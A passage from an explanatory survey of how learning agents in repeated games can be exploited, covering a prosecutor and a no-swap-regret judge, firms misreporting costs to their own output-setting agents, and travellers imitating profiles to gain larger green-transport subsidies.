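A no-swap-regret receiver limits the sender to roughly what it could have achieved by committing to a rule. In the courtroom example, a judge who learned this way would convict at most about 60% of defendants in the long run, even if the prosecutor lied about his results and could predict her response to each one. This assumes she finds out afterwards whether her verdicts were right.

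The prosecutor can also get close to 60% without being able to commit, by using the same rule every time and letting the judge learn it. If *s* is the judge's average swap regret, Lin and Chen prove that the prosecutor can exceed the commitment payoff by at most an amount proportional to *s*, but may fall short of it by an amount proportional to √*s*, which is much larger when *s* is small. The best investigation leaves the judge almost indifferent, so a small error by her can lose him a conviction. He can make the evidence stronger by a margin *m*, which reduces convictions roughly in proportion to *m*. A judge whose average swap regret is *s* can then wrongly acquit in only about *s*/*m* of cases. His total shortfall, *m* + *s*/*m*, is smallest when *m* is √*s*.

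### False reports and imitation

People increasingly use learning agents to bid or set prices for them, and these users can mislead their own agents. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) considers two firms that each tell a no-regret agent their production cost and let it decide how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus total output, and each firm's true cost is 1/2 per unit.

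| Costs reported by firms 1 and 2 | Output of firms 1 and 2 | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (the truth) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

If firm 1 understates its cost, its agent produces too much, and firm 2's agent learns to produce less. Firm 1 gains and firm 2 loses. When both firms misreport as well as they can, they end up in the third row, both worse off than if they had told the truth. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, misreporting leaves both users better off.

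Firm 1's own agent is the only one with a false belief here, and that belief benefits firm 1. Firm 2's agent learns correctly from real prices, but firm 2 loses. The false report works as a commitment to high output, so firm 1's profit of 1/32, or about 0.031, is exactly its Stackelberg value in this market. By Hartline's definition, firm 1 therefore hasn't manipulated firm 2's agent.

*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) studies people who mislead a regulator. The regulator pays travellers to choose greener transport, and pays more to those who seem to need more persuading. In earlier models, people could report a false profile. Here, the regulator infers each person's profile from their past choices, so anyone who wants a bigger subsidy has to keep choosing as someone with a different profile would.

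Suppose, with invented numbers, that the regulator would pay 1 per train journey to a traveller who values the train at 1 more than the car, and 2.5 to one who values it at 3 less. In the model, people choose the train or the car with probabilities that depend on these values and the subsidy.

| Traveller's behaviour | Subsidy | Chance of taking the train | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 88% | 1.76 |
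| Lies on a form, then travels as usual | 2.5 | 97% | 3.40 |
| Imitates a car lover | 2.5 | 38% | 1.32 |
| Imitates a car lover before the regulator is convinced | 1 | 12% | 0.24 |

The regulator pays only for train journeys, and the imitator has to give up most of them. The longer the regulator takes to tell profiles apart, the longer this unprofitable early stage lasts. Araldo and colleagues therefore find that uncertainty about people's profiles can help the regulator by deterring imitation, although it also makes the subsidies less well targeted. They prove an upper limit on an imitator's gain that tightens as profiles become harder to distinguish, and simulations based on London travel data show the same deterrent effect.

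Their result assumes that the imitator picks one false profile and keeps it. They argue that this is more realistic than letting people switch profiles freely, but a shaper exploits a mean-based learner by switching. For example, a traveller might drive for a few months to build up a record, then take the train and collect the higher subsidy until the record reflected the change. A regulator that gives old and new choices equal weight would be slow to notice the switch.

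### What a fixed strategy can already take

The game-theoretic definition does not depend on the shaper's intentions. If the weather, rather than a shaper, caused the change from Top to Bottom in Deng and colleagues' game, the target would make the same mistakes. The definition identifies learners that an opponent could exploit. Deciding whether a particular opponent meant to exploit them would require something like Ward and colleagues' test.

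The definition also doesn't depend on whether the exploiter tells the truth. The employer who stops paying and the sender who reverses a code both count as exploiting a manipulable learner for the same reason, although the employer has told the worker nothing false and the sender has arguably lied.

The definition also excludes any gain the shaper can get without varying its play. The prosecutor who gets 60% of defendants convicted earns exactly his Stackelberg value, so he does not count as manipulating anyone. If a policy for a whole episode is treated as a single action, the same holds for the kind of extortion M-FOS learned, because the extortioner can announce its policy and never change it.

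Better learning doesn't protect the learner in such cases. Deng and colleagues prove that a shaper can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner by repeating nearly the same strategy in every round, as long as none of the learner's actions is redundant. The learner settles on its best reply to that strategy, however unequal the result. A learner that held out for better terms, as the level-2 receiver does in the ultimatum game, would have high regret against a shaper that didn't change its strategy.
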